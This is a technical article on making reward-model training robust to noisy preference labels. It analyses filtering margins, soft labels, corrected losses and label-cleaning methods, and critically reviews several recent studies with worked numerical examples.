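When standard errors differ between pairs, the learned gap depends on D/s rather than D alone. Suppose an essay has a true reward of 1, a short answer 0.5 and a reference answer 0. The developer compares the essay with the reference at a standard error of 2, and the short answer with the reference at a standard error of 0.5. The essay then leads the reference by half a standard error, and the short answer leads it by one. Without a margin, the reward model learns gaps of 0.81 and 1.67, so it ranks the short answer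 above the better essay. With the scaled margin at k = 2, the gaps are 2.38 and 4.77. Hard labels cause this mistake even without the margin, which enlarges both gaps but leaves their ratio at about two to one.

A fixed margin makes the ratio worse. With a threshold of 1 on the measured gap, the learned gaps become 1.15 for the essay and 4.77 for the short answer, a ratio of more than four to one. The learned gap grows roughly in proportion to kD/s under a strict scaled margin, but to cD/s² under a strict fixed margin c, where it varies with the inverse square of the noise s. This is a reason to prefer scaled margins that doesn't depend on how many labels are correct.

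Direct comparisons between the essay and the short answer would help the reward model rank them correctly, but most responses appear in only one pair. The distortion also occurs across prompts. If judges score factual answers more consistently than essays, the reward model learns larger gaps on factual questions, and reinforcement learning with a single β changes the language model more on those questions.

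### How much information the margin discards

Suppose again that many similar pairs share one true gap, and that the developer wants to estimate it. The measured gaps contain a certain amount of information (Fisher information, the reciprocal of the variance of the best possible estimate). A hard label keeps only the sign of each measured gap, and so retains the fraction

φ(x)² / (Φ(x)Φ(−x)), with x = D/s,

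where φ is the standard normal density. At a true gap of zero this is 2/π, or 64%, so the hard label loses 36% of what the measured gap contains. At a true gap of one standard error it retains 44%, and at two standard errors 13%. Hard labels are thus most informative about truly close pairs. When the gap is large, nearly every label names the same response, and the labels barely distinguish a gap of two standard errors from a gap of three.

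A mild margin helps with close pairs because it stops the weakest measurements from counting as much as the strongest. The developer can only drop pairs whose *measured* gap is small, and the sign of a very small measured gap is close to random. For true gaps near zero, the labels left after applying a margin retain the fraction 2φ(k)²/Φ(−k) of the original information, counted over all measured pairs, including dropped ones. This is 81% at k = 0.6, 74% at k = 1 and 26% at k = 2. A margin loses information on larger gaps. For example, at a true gap of one standard error, a margin of k = 1 cuts the retained information from 44% to 22%.

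To see the total effect, suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of many features of a response, the features are independent and normally distributed, and all pairs are equally noisy. The relative sizes of the weights then determine the ranking. The table shows how much information about these relative sizes each kind of training retains per measured pair. At 50%, the developer needs twice as many measured pairs for the same precision.

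| Training data | True gaps much smaller than the noise | Running example (equal spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gaps, by regression | 100% | 100% |
| Soft labels, all pairs | almost 100% | 92% |
| Hard labels, all pairs | 64% | 48% |
| Hard labels, k = 0.5 | 80% | 50% |
| Hard labels, k = 1 | 74% | 39% |
| Hard labels, k = 2 | 26% | 10% |
| Hard labels, as many as at k = 1 but chosen at random | 20% | 23% |

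The soft labels here are posterior probabilities. Fixed and scaled margins coincide when noise is equal, so they share the same rows.

Filtering beats randomly removing the same number of pairs by a wide margin. It beats labelling every pair only when k is small or the noise is much larger than the true gaps, and it never beats soft labels. These comparisons hold the number of measured pairs fixed. In the running example, each label kept at k = 1 is worth 1.7 unfiltered labels, which matters to a developer who can measure pairs easily but wants a small training set.

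### Where a margin can still help

The calculation assumes that the reward model averages over similar pairs. A large network that sees the same data repeatedly can instead memorise each label, including the false ones, which then distort the scores of similar responses. Removing doubtful labels before training prevents some of this distortion.

An early example is *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), which trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model to predict which of two statements on a political question a person would agree with more. Participants rated six statements each on a seven-point scale, and the researchers turned the ratings into pairs. When they dropped every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less, training was faster and evaluation results were better than when they dropped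 only exact ties. The results were better even on an evaluation set that still contained the one-point differences, so the improvement was not just due to an easier test. The paper gives no figures for the comparison.

The first version of the model had only 6,639 training pairs and began to overfit after half a pass through them. A plausible explanation is that it memorised statements, since many pairs shared a statement and the model had seen most statements several times by then. The margin was fixed, although the data would have allowed something closer to a margin scaled to the noise in each pair. Participants had rated every statement twice, but the researchers used the repeats to exclude about a third of the participants as unreliable rather than to estimate that noise.

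Filtering can also help when the noise model is wrong. If a developer badly underestimates the noise, the soft labels will be nearly hard, but dropping the pairs whose estimated reward differences are closest to zero still removes many of the worst labels.

Systematic error is harder to filter out. Suppose a judge overrates longer responses by 0.3, and the shorter response in a pair is truly better by 0.2. The measured gap then favours the longer response by 0.1 on average. With a standard error of 1, a margin of k = 1 limits the damage by removing 68% of such pairs, but the share of false preferences among the rest rises from 54% to 58%. Filtering raises the share of labels that match the average measured gap, whether that gap comes from bias or a real difference in quality. With a standard error of 0.02, nearly all of these pairs pass with false labels, and only the fixed minimum gap described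 earlier would remove them.

### Responses that disappear

A scaled margin removes a much larger share of pairs from some parts of the dataset than from others. Suppose half the pairs are factual answers with a standard error of 0.5 and half are essays with a standard error of 2, and true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 in both halves. At k = 2, the filter keeps 37% of the factual pairs and 7% of the essay pairs, so the filtered dataset is 83% factual. The developer can restore the balance by setting a quota for each type of task or by scoring essays more often before filtering.

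Filtering also makes pairs of excellent responses rare. In the running example, the filter at k = 2 keeps 16% of all pairs, but only about 6% of pairs in which both responses are in the top tenth. A language model in training, or a program that picks the best of many outputs, soon produces mostly such responses, so the reward model has to rank responses that were rarely compared in its training data.

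Filtering can also remove most comparisons involving middling responses, because their rewards are closer to those of the other responses. Take three responses with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a standard error of 0.4 for each gap. At k = 2, 69% of the comparisons between the best and the worst survive, but only 23% of those that involve the middle one. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the squared error that is inversely proportional to a measure of how well the comparisons connect the responses. The measure is zero if the responses split into groups with no comparisons between them. For the three responses, it is 1 with equal numbers of comparisons and about 0.6 after filtering, so the bound rises by a factor of 1.7, even before accounting for the smaller number of labels. The theory assumes a fixed list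 of responses common to all prompts. With free text, comparisons can connect responses only through shared features, such as a tone or a type of argument.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a related conclusion about direct preference optimisation (DPO). They prove that a training step does not change the probability of a high-reward response that never appears in the comparisons. This cannot hold exactly for a neural network, because its parameters affect many responses, but the loss still contains no direct signal about the missing response. Pan and colleagues advise developers who filter for clear preferences to check that good responses remain well represented.

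### The preference-difference study

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment on removing close pairs. They trained a reward model on a full dataset, used it to predict the reward gap of every training pair, and trained a new reward model on only the pairs where the absolute value of this gap, which they call the preference difference, was largest.

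**The derivation.** Let d be the gap that the model predicts in favour of the labelled winner, and p the probability that this response would win a fresh comparison. Labels from endless annotators would amount to a soft label of p, whereas the dataset has a single hard label. The two losses differ by (1 − p)d. The paper takes the average of the square of this difference over the dataset and writes it as

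[Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(d²),

where E is the average over pairs and Var the variance. It concludes that pairs with large and consistent values of p bring the training loss closer to the ideal one.

The product is valid only if p and d are unrelated, but the paper computes p from d, as σ(d). The paper also does not account for the second factor, E(d²). The averages and variances that Lin and colleagues report for Llama 2 imply that E(d²) rises from 2.8 in the full dataset to 4.5 after filtering.

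Without the faulty step, a pair contributes (d/(1 + e^d))² to the average. This is zero at d = 0, 0.036 at 0.5 and 0.072 at 1. It peaks at 0.078 near d = 1.3, then falls to 0.057 at 2 and 0.020 at 3. By this measure, the closest pairs do no harm, because both labels give the same loss when the predicted gap is zero. The derivation can justify preferring pairs with wide gaps over pairs with moderate ones, but not removing near-ties. If annotators choose each winner with probability p, the differences cancel on average over many pairs, so they are random error rather than a bias, as the paper calls them.

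The experiments used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people compared two replies by an AI assistant for helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers set aside 40,000 of its 160,000 training pairs for reinforcement learning and used the rest for the reward model. They kept between 40% and 90% of the pairs, choosing those with the largest predicted gaps, and held the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs constant. Random subsets of the same sizes served as controls.

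This is a fixed margin on a model's prediction. Nobody measured either response repeatedly, so there is no standard error to scale the margin by. Because the rule ignores the sign of the gap, it also keeps pairs where the first reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one.

To check that the predicted gap reflects how clear a preference is, the researchers sorted 512 training pairs into five equal groups by predicted gap and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair 12 times. In the group with the smallest gaps, all 12 verdicts agreed for less than 40% of the pairs, and nearly 40% of the pairs split between 6–6 and 9–3. In the group with the largest gaps, all 12 verdicts agreed for over 50% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's labels less than half the time in the smallest-gap group and 83% of the time in the largest-gap group.

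GPT-4's verdicts were more consistent on clearer pairs, but the difference in consistency was modest compared with the difference in agreement with the labels. Random variation in GPT-4's answers therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement on close pairs. GPT-4 and the original annotators probably judged many of those pairs by different standards. Reward models trained with the reverse filter, which kept the pairs with the smallest gaps, picked the preferred response less than half the time. Labels with purely random errors would still have been correct slightly more than half the time, so this result also suggests systematic disagreement among the close pairs.

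On 1,000 test pairs, the Llama 2 reward models had similar accuracy whether the developers had filtered the training data by gap, reduced it at random or left it whole. The paper emphasises "calibrated accuracy", the probability that the model assigns to the preferred response under the Bradley–Terry formula, averaged over the test pairs. Calibrated accuracy rose as the filter became stricter and fell as random subsets became smaller.

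Calibrated accuracy depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on the ranking. If a model scores the preferred response 1 point higher in 70% of test pairs and 1 point lower in the other 30%, its accuracy is 70% and its calibrated accuracy is 0.7σ(1) + 0.3σ(−1), or 59%. Doubling all of its scores raises calibrated accuracy to 65%, and tripling them raises it to 68%, without changing how the model ranks any pair. Larger multipliers bring calibrated accuracy arbitrarily close to 70%.

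This filter could cause such inflation. If the first reward model partly memorised its training labels, labels that contradict the quality of the responses would have pulled its predicted gaps towards zero, and labels that match the quality would have widened them. Keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps would then remove more of the contradicting labels, just as a margin on a measured gap does. A random subset has no such effect, and a model trained for fewer steps on less data may end up with smaller gaps.

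The reported results show only that calibrated accuracy rises while accuracy stays the same, which inflated scores would also produce. The gain would be real if the filtered model still assigned higher probability to the held-out labels than the unfiltered model did after each model's scores were multiplied by the constant that fits them best.

**Win rates.** The researchers used the reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared each language model's answers on 512 test prompts with the responses that annotators had preferred. The table shows how often each model's answers won. For subsets, it gives the best result over all the proportions tried, with that proportion in brackets.

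| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

The filtered data also gave the best result with direct preference optimisation on Llama 2, at 73.6% compared with 66.8% for all pairs and 62.2% for the best random subset.

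With 512 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points. Choosing the best of several proportions also makes the subsets look better than they are. For Mistral, a random 60% of the pairs beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which gives a sense of how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the filter. Still, the advantage of filtering is probably real, because filtered subsets beat random ones of equal size at nearly every proportion and for all three models.

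The cause of the gain is less clear. The filtered reward models were no more accurate on the test pairs, yet the language models trained with them did better. Larger reward gaps would explain this, because they make reinforcement learning change the language model more at the same β. If so, lowering β with the unfiltered reward model would have brought part of the same gain. Comparing language models at equal distance from their starting behaviour would show whether this is the cause. Performance usually fell again when the filter removed more than half of the data. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to an oversimplified picture of the preferences.

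### Experiments with known noise

A year earlier, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added noise on purpose in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. An 11-billion-parameter model supplied the true rewards for summaries and dialogue replies. In one condition, the researchers added normally distributed errors to the rewards before comparing them, as in the running example. In another they drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and in a third they reversed a fixed share of labels at random. They then removed pairs whose true rewards were close and trained a small language model on the rest by direct preference optimisation.

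Filtering improved the results at every noise level when errors depended on the gap. Requiring the better response to have at least an 80% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula worked well, although it removed more than half of the pairs. A 99% threshold removed so many pairs that performance suffered. Filtering did not help against random reversals, which are as common among pairs with wide gaps as among pairs with narrow ones.

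These conditions favour a filter because Gao and colleagues removed pairs by their true gaps, which a developer normally cannot see. Selecting by the true gap also avoids the inflation described above, since the choice does not depend on the error that decided the label. The experiment had no random-removal control and no soft labels, but it did show why reducing noise can help so much. When fewer than 30% of preferences were false, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

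Luo and colleagues simulated the effect of ambiguous labels, not of filtering, though their results seem to favour filtering. They trained small networks on 16,384 comparisons between two actions with known rewards. For 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true probability of preferring the first action with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6. As they replaced more labels, the trained models lost more true reward by choosing the wrong action, and the results varied more between runs.

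Those labels can mislead the reward model about the size of the gap between two rewards, as when a pair with a true preference probability of 0.95 receives a label of 0.5. In a genuine near-tie, an evenly split label is correct and teaches the model that the two rewards are close. The experiment also never removed the ambiguous pairs, so it shows that clear labels are better than ambiguous ones, but not that dropping a pair is better than training on its ambiguous label.

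The same caution applies to a theorem in the paper, which bounds the reward lost through wrong choices by a constant times the reward model's squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). The number α describes how rarely the best response is nearly tied with another, from 0, where near-ties can be common, to 1, where there are none. Ignoring the constant, a squared error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.22 at α = 0 and 0.01 as α approaches 1. Clear preferences thus make learning much easier. But α describes the prompts on which someone will use the reward model, and deleting close pairs from the training set does not make preferences on those prompts any clearer.

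Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a way to estimate how much reward is lost by training on a smaller dataset. They used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true rewards for up to 300,000 pairs and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the resulting labels. They then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward it achieved. That reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

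For the two smaller reward models, the researchers repeated the experiment with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. The curve kept the same form, though for the smallest model it explained 95% of the variation in reward, down from 99% without noise. A reward model can evidently keep improving with more data even when about a third of its labels are wrong.

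Growth this slow also means that removing pairs from a large dataset does little harm. On such a curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 loses about a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000. Keeping only 16%, as at k = 2 in the running example, loses about a quarter. Filtering could easily make up for that if it makes the remaining labels much better. However, Aouad and colleagues did not filter any pairs, and they varied the number of comparisons by adding or removing whole prompts with 300 pairs each. A margin removes pairs within each prompt and changes which kinds of pair remain, so the loss could be smaller or larger.

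### Wide gaps or good responses?

When a filter improves results, it may be because the responses it keeps are better. Pairs with large reward gaps often contain an unusually good response, which a language model trained directly on those pairs learns to imitate.

Pan and colleagues separated the two effects by building datasets that varied the quality of the preferred response and the size of the gap independently, using a reward model to score several responses to each prompt. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on each dataset by direct preference optimisation and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following with a correction for answer length. Each result is an average over three runs.

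When gaps were kept similar, better preferred responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points for wide gaps and 7.1 points for narrow ones. When the preferred responses were identical, widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Most of the benefit of wide gaps in this kind of training may therefore come from better preferred responses. Developers could get that benefit by generating better responses, without dropping close pairs.

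The result does not carry over directly to reward models. Direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the preferred response itself, so the language model can copy its strengths. A reward model produces no text and has to score both good and poor responses correctly, so the rejected responses may matter more in its training than Pan and colleagues found for language models.

### The missing comparison

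No published experiment appears to have compared a scaled margin, a fixed margin, random removal and soft labels by training reward models on the same repeated measurements. Each study above omits at least two of the four, and none sets a margin using each pair's standard error.

A fair test would give every method the same number of judge calls and include pairs whose noise levels differ widely, to tell the two margins apart. It would also use unfiltered test pairs with trusted labels and report results separately for small and large gaps, because a filtered test set hides the harm done by dropping close pairs. Before comparing predicted probabilities, the researchers would have to rescale each model's rewards on separate held-out pairs.

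If the noise estimates are good and the model does not memorise its labels, the calculations above suggest that soft labels would perform best in such a test and random removal worst. A scaled margin should roughly match hard labels on all pairs at k = 0.5 and do worse than them at k = 2, unless the developer can measure many more pairs to make up for those the margin drops. With poor noise estimates or heavy memorisation, this order could change, and theory does not predict by how much.

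## Other ways to make reward-model training robust to noise

A developer can keep every pair and change how the reward model learns from the labels. Most methods for doing this come from research on human labels, where nobody has scored a response repeatedly, so there is no standard error to use. These methods instead use an assumed share of wrong labels, an annotator's statement of how clear the choice was, or the reward model's own behaviour during training.

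### Label smoothing and corrected losses

Constant label smoothing gives every pair the same soft label. Let ε be the assumed share of false preferences and d the predicted gap in favour of the labelled winner. The loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted gap d equals log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at ε = 0.1. Larger gaps raise the loss, so even if the network memorises a false preference, its confidence is limited.

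However, smoothing does not undo the effect of wrong labels on the average. Suppose A would win 95% of the labels across many similar pairs, but random mistakes reverse a tenth of all labels. A's share falls to 86%, and smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the average target further, to 79%. The learned gap should be 2.94, but the mistakes reduce it to 1.82 and smoothing reduces it further, to 1.31.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term and rescale:

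[−(1 − ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, let L be the ordinary loss on the correct label and L′ the loss on the reversed one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the loss before division is (1 − ε)L − εL′. With probability ε the label is reversed, and the loss is (1 − ε)L′ − εL. The L′ terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 − 2ε)L, and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L. The correction assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, that ε is below one half, and that the developer knows ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation.

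Since log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, smoothing adds εd to the ordinary loss, which penalises large predicted gaps, while the correction subtracts εd/(1 − 2ε), which rewards them. The corrected loss on a single pair therefore has no lower bound. It is correct only on average over many similar pairs, and a network that memorises its labels can keep lowering it by widening every gap. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded outputs.

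The correction also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same precision as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 4 times at 0.25 and 25 times at 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both losses on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept 12,000 pairs of generated reviews whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, used 10,000 of them for training and reversed 40% of the preferences at random. They trained reward models and used them for reinforcement learning. The resulting reviews had a mean reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. In direct preference optimisation, smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss (0.83 against 0.88), and the correction again did best (0.99).

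This test suited the correction unusually well because the errors were random and the researchers had removed the near-ties. The differences were smaller on unaltered human labels, with an assumed ε of 0.1. Llama 2's win rate improved on the starting model's by 51% with the correction, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with smoothing.

A third option changes the predicted probability instead of the loss. If mistakes reverse a share ε of the labels, the labelled response wins with probability (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d), and the developer minimises the negative logarithm of that. With the right ε and enough data, this loss is still lowest at the correct gap, which weakens Chowdhury and colleagues' objection that it is a biased estimate of the loss on clean labels. The loss also has a lower limit on every pair, and labels that contradict a confident prediction have little effect on training. At ε = 0.1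 and d = −5, its gradient is 0.05, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary loss.

### Why one flip rate fails for close pairs

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. In the first, every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. In the second, which includes measurement error, the better response is labeled as preferred with probability σ(D/ω), where D is the true gap between the responses and ω sets the noise level, so labels are more likely to be wrong when the gap is small.

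In the running example, a quarter of all labels are false, but the chance of a false label falls as the measured gap grows, from 42% at a gap of 0.3 to 24% at 1, 8% at 2 and 2% at 3. Smoothing with ε = 0.25 sets every target to 0.75, which is too high for pairs with a gap of 0.3 and too low for pairs with a gap of 2 or 3.

The corrected loss has a more serious problem. Setting ε = 0.25 implies that at most 75% of labels are correct for any kind of pair. Pairs with a true gap above 0.67 standard errors are labelled correctly more often than that, so their average loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows towards infinity. Half of all pairs in the running example have a true gap that large.

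Giving each pair its own flip rate doesn't fix the correction, because the formula requires the chance that measurement error will reverse the pair's true order. That chance, Φ(−|D|/s), depends on the true gap D, which is unknown. The developer can instead calculate the chance that an observed label is false, given the pair's measured gap. But putting that chance into the smoothing formula just gives the soft label based on measured uncertainty.

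Im and Li also show that a correction may be unnecessary when preferences are clear. They model training examples as two clusters and prove that ordinary preference losses can keep the test error near zero for flip rates up to

½ − O(((2 + γ)/γ) √(log N / N)),

where N is the number of labels and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. They extend the result to noise that depends on the gap by substituting one matching flip rate. That works only because they also require the clusters to stay clear of the boundary between them, so near-ties hardly occur.

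### Margins inside the loss

A loss margin m changes the Bradley–Terry loss to −log σ(d − m). Unlike a margin on the measured gap, it keeps every pair. The reward model must score the labelled winner more than m above the loser for the loss to fall below 0.69.

A constant loss margin does not protect against false preferences. At a predicted gap of zero, a margin of m = 1 raises the gradient from 0.50 to 0.73 whether the label is right or wrong. It also inflates the learned gap, from 0.40 to 0.72 when the true gap is a quarter of a standard error and from 1.67 to 2.49 when the true gap is one standard error.

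Two related losses limit the predicted gap, d, between the labelled winner and loser. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), stops training on a pair once the gap reaches 1, and a squared loss, (d − ½)², pulls the gap towards ½. Over many similar pairs, the hinge loss gives a gap of 1 whether 55% or 95% of the labels favour A. The squared loss gives 0.05 and 0.45, so the gap stays small when the labels are almost evenly split. In the film-review test with 40% of labels randomly flipped, direct training reached a mean reward of 0.90 with the hinge loss and 0.82 with the squared loss, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO.

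**Annotated strength.** If annotators state how strongly they prefer a response, the developer can make the loss margin proportional to the stated strength. When a near-tie is labeled "slightly better", the reward model then only has to score the preferred response a little higher than the other. This assumes that the strength levels are evenly spaced and that stated strength reflects the true difference between the responses.

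Khorasani and colleagues tested whether preference strength predicts agreement between annotators in HelpSteer3, a public dataset with strengths from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator at a time and looked at pairs on which the others agreed. The held-out annotator chose the same response 96% of the time when the others' average strength was at most 1.5, and always did when it was higher. Strength is therefore somewhat informative about label reliability, although the check excludes pairs on which the remaining annotators disagreed.

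**Margins adapted to the pair.** γ-PO adjusts the loss margin during training, raising it for pairs that the model already separates well and lowering it for those it separates poorly. This reduces the influence of doubtful labels, but the model may also separate a pair poorly because it has not yet learned to judge it.

### Uncertainty-normalised margins

Khorasani and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, combines these strengths with a noise scale for each prompt in one of two ways. Let d be the reward gap implied by the language model in training, a the annotated strength and q the noise scale. Both forms minimise −log σ(x), where

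- the advantage-only form uses x = d/q − a;
- the whole-residual form uses x = (d − a)/q.

In the advantage-only form, x is positive only when d exceeds aq, so the required gap grows with the estimated noise. In the whole-residual form, the required gap stays at a, and a larger q only flattens the loss around that gap. For a weak preference (a = 1), the two forms compare as follows.

| Noise scale q | Required gap, advantage-only | Required gap, whole-residual | Gradient at d = 0, advantage-only | Gradient at d = 0, whole-residual |
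|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

The right form depends on what a strength means. If "2" describes a difference in quality, noise should not change the threshold. If it describes a difference relative to the noise, a "2" on a noisier prompt implies a larger true gap. The agreement check cannot distinguish between these meanings. A developer with repeated scores has both the measured gap M, in reward units, and the t value M/s, in units of noise.

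To fit the scale q, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and trained five auxiliary language models, each on four of the groups with q fixed at 1. Each auxiliary model predicted the gaps for the group it had not been trained on. The researchers then trained a small network to predict q from a numerical summary of the prompt by minimising the whole-residual loss on those predicted gaps. They constrained q to stay between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1, then froze it and trained the language model itself.

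A prompt gets a large q when the auxiliary models' gaps fall short of the annotated strengths. An earlier version, which trained q and the language model together without fixing q's mean, ended with an average q of 1.99 because most gaps fell short and raising q lowered the loss on all of those.

The table shows how often a separate reward model scored each method's answers above those of ordinary DPO, counting ties as half a win. The two language models had one billion and eight billion parameters, and the test prompts came from HelpSteer3.

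| Method | 1 billion, 400 prompts | 1 billion, 800 prompts | 8 billion, 400 prompts | 8 billion, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength margin, q = 1 | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Advantage-only | 58.3% | 56.9% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual | 58.8% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Whole-residual, per-token rewards | 62.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The experiments don't establish which form is better. With the smaller model, each form did better on one of the two sets of prompts. With the larger model, the whole-residual form did better on both, but the threshold wasn't the only difference between the two forms. The whole-residual form used a scale fitted with the small auxiliary models, while the advantage-only form used one fitted with the large ones.

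Win rates of 55% to 57% in the paper's main results are weak evidence of an improvement. The γ-PO baseline won 54.6% of comparisons against ordinary DPO with the smaller model on 800 prompts (95% interval 51.3% to 57.9%), even though the two methods were practically the same. By the formulas in the appendix, γ-PO changed each margin by less than 0.0001. The main results also come from a single training seed.

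The per-token version, which divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length, had a clearer lead. Learning the scale seems to have contributed. On 800 prompts, the larger model trained this way beat an otherwise identical one with q = 1 in 57.7% of cases (54.3% to 61.0%).

**Scale and annotation noise.** Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that a prompt's scale is annotation noise. They prove that a prompt can get a larger scale just because its responses vary more in length, even if the margins and per-token gaps are the same. They also show when the margins for one prompt determine its scale, assuming the values of x are known. This happens when no set of scores for the responses could reproduce every margin. For example, if A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 1, no scores fit, so the scale is determined. Excluding records that compare a response with itself, only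 12 of the 22,756 training prompts in HelpSteer3 had such margins.

A separate experiment trained a network to predict annotator disagreement and used its output as the scale. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with actual disagreement on held-out prompts, yet the resulting models beat DPO in 52% to 56% of comparisons. Good results are therefore weak evidence that a scale has captured the noise.

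The method trains a language model, and nobody appears to have tested it on a reward model. Its largest gain came from a version that divides by response length. This division addresses a problem specific to log-probabilities, and reward-model scores may not have a similar problem.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

A reward model can also estimate the noise itself by predicting a mean μ and a variance v for each response. If the two rewards vary independently and normally, A wins with probability

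Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(v_A + v_B)),

and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label. The model can represent a near-tie by a small difference in means or by a large variance. Something else has to fix the scale, such as the quality labels that Fang and colleagues added.

When a label contradicts the current ranking, the model can lower this loss by moving the means closer together or by increasing the standard deviation. Suppose the model puts B ahead of A by two standard deviations, but A is labeled as better. The loss is 3.78. Doubling the standard deviation lowers it to 1.84 without changing the ranking, and cuts the gradient on the means from 2.37 to 0.76. The smaller gradient is desirable if the labels on such responses are close to random. If they are correct but hard to learn, the model keeps the wrong ranking and its error appears as uncertainty.

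Khorasani and colleagues describe Ada-DPO, which limits this problem in direct preference optimisation. It divides each pair's predicted gap by a scale for that pair and multiplies the loss by the same scale, so the gradient from a label that contradicts the prediction never drops below 0.5. In one dialogue experiment, Ada-DPO won 56.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 53.4% for ordinary DPO. LogNormal MixDPO is simpler and learns one distribution of sensitivity to reward gaps for the whole dataset. It won between 48% and 50% of comparisons with DPO in the four HelpSteer3 tests.

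A developer who has measured the standard error s of each gap can add s² to the variance in the formula. The learned part of the variance then only has to account for other variation, such as differences in taste between annotators.

### Discarding or flipping implausible labels

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual labels. Early in training, a high loss therefore suggests that a label contradicts the rest of the data. The simplest cleaning method is to train briefly, discard a share of the pairs with the highest loss and continue training on the rest. The developer can instead keep all the pairs and reverse the most implausible labels, but this introduces a false preference whenever the original label was correct.

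A model that chooses its own training data can reinforce its early mistakes. Co-teaching, introduced in 2018, reduces this risk by training two models with different starting weights. In each batch, each model selects the examples on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. This exchange helps only where the two models make different mistakes.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 such methods with ordinary training and with their own new method, SelectiveRM. They converted ratings of single responses from three public datasets to high or low labels and reversed some of the labels in the training data. They then trained a small network to predict the labels from a frozen model's numerical representation of each response. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test labels for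 ordinary training and four of the methods.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss corrected with estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE, the best earlier method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching thus did about as well as a corrected loss, and later methods did considerably better on two of the datasets.

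**Hard but correct labels.** Cleaning by loss removes labels that contradict the model's ranking, but that ranking may be wrong. Suppose a dataset has 900 familiar pairs and 100 unusual ones, such as pairs in which a hesitant answer is right and a confident one is wrong, and 10% of the labels are false. The model ranks 95% of the familiar pairs correctly but only 30% of the unusual ones, and the developer discards every label that contradicts its ranking.

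Among the familiar pairs, the share of false labels drops from 10% to 0.6%. Among the unusual pairs, 63 of the 90 correct labels disappear along with 3 of the 10 false ones, so the share of false labels rises to 21%. Overall accuracy still improves from 90% to nearly 99%, which masks the higher share of false labels among the unusual pairs. The model then continues training on data that reinforces its mistake.

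Counts of suspicious labels can mislead in the same way. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a classifier finds implausible. It flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in the three datasets in the comparison, but 39% in HH-RLHF. Im and Li mention estimates of more than 25% for HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues' 321,600 HH-RLHF examples are about twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that they treated each response on its own as good or bad. A response that beat a terrible alternative may still be poor, so a label that is correct for the pair can look wrong when the response is judged alone.

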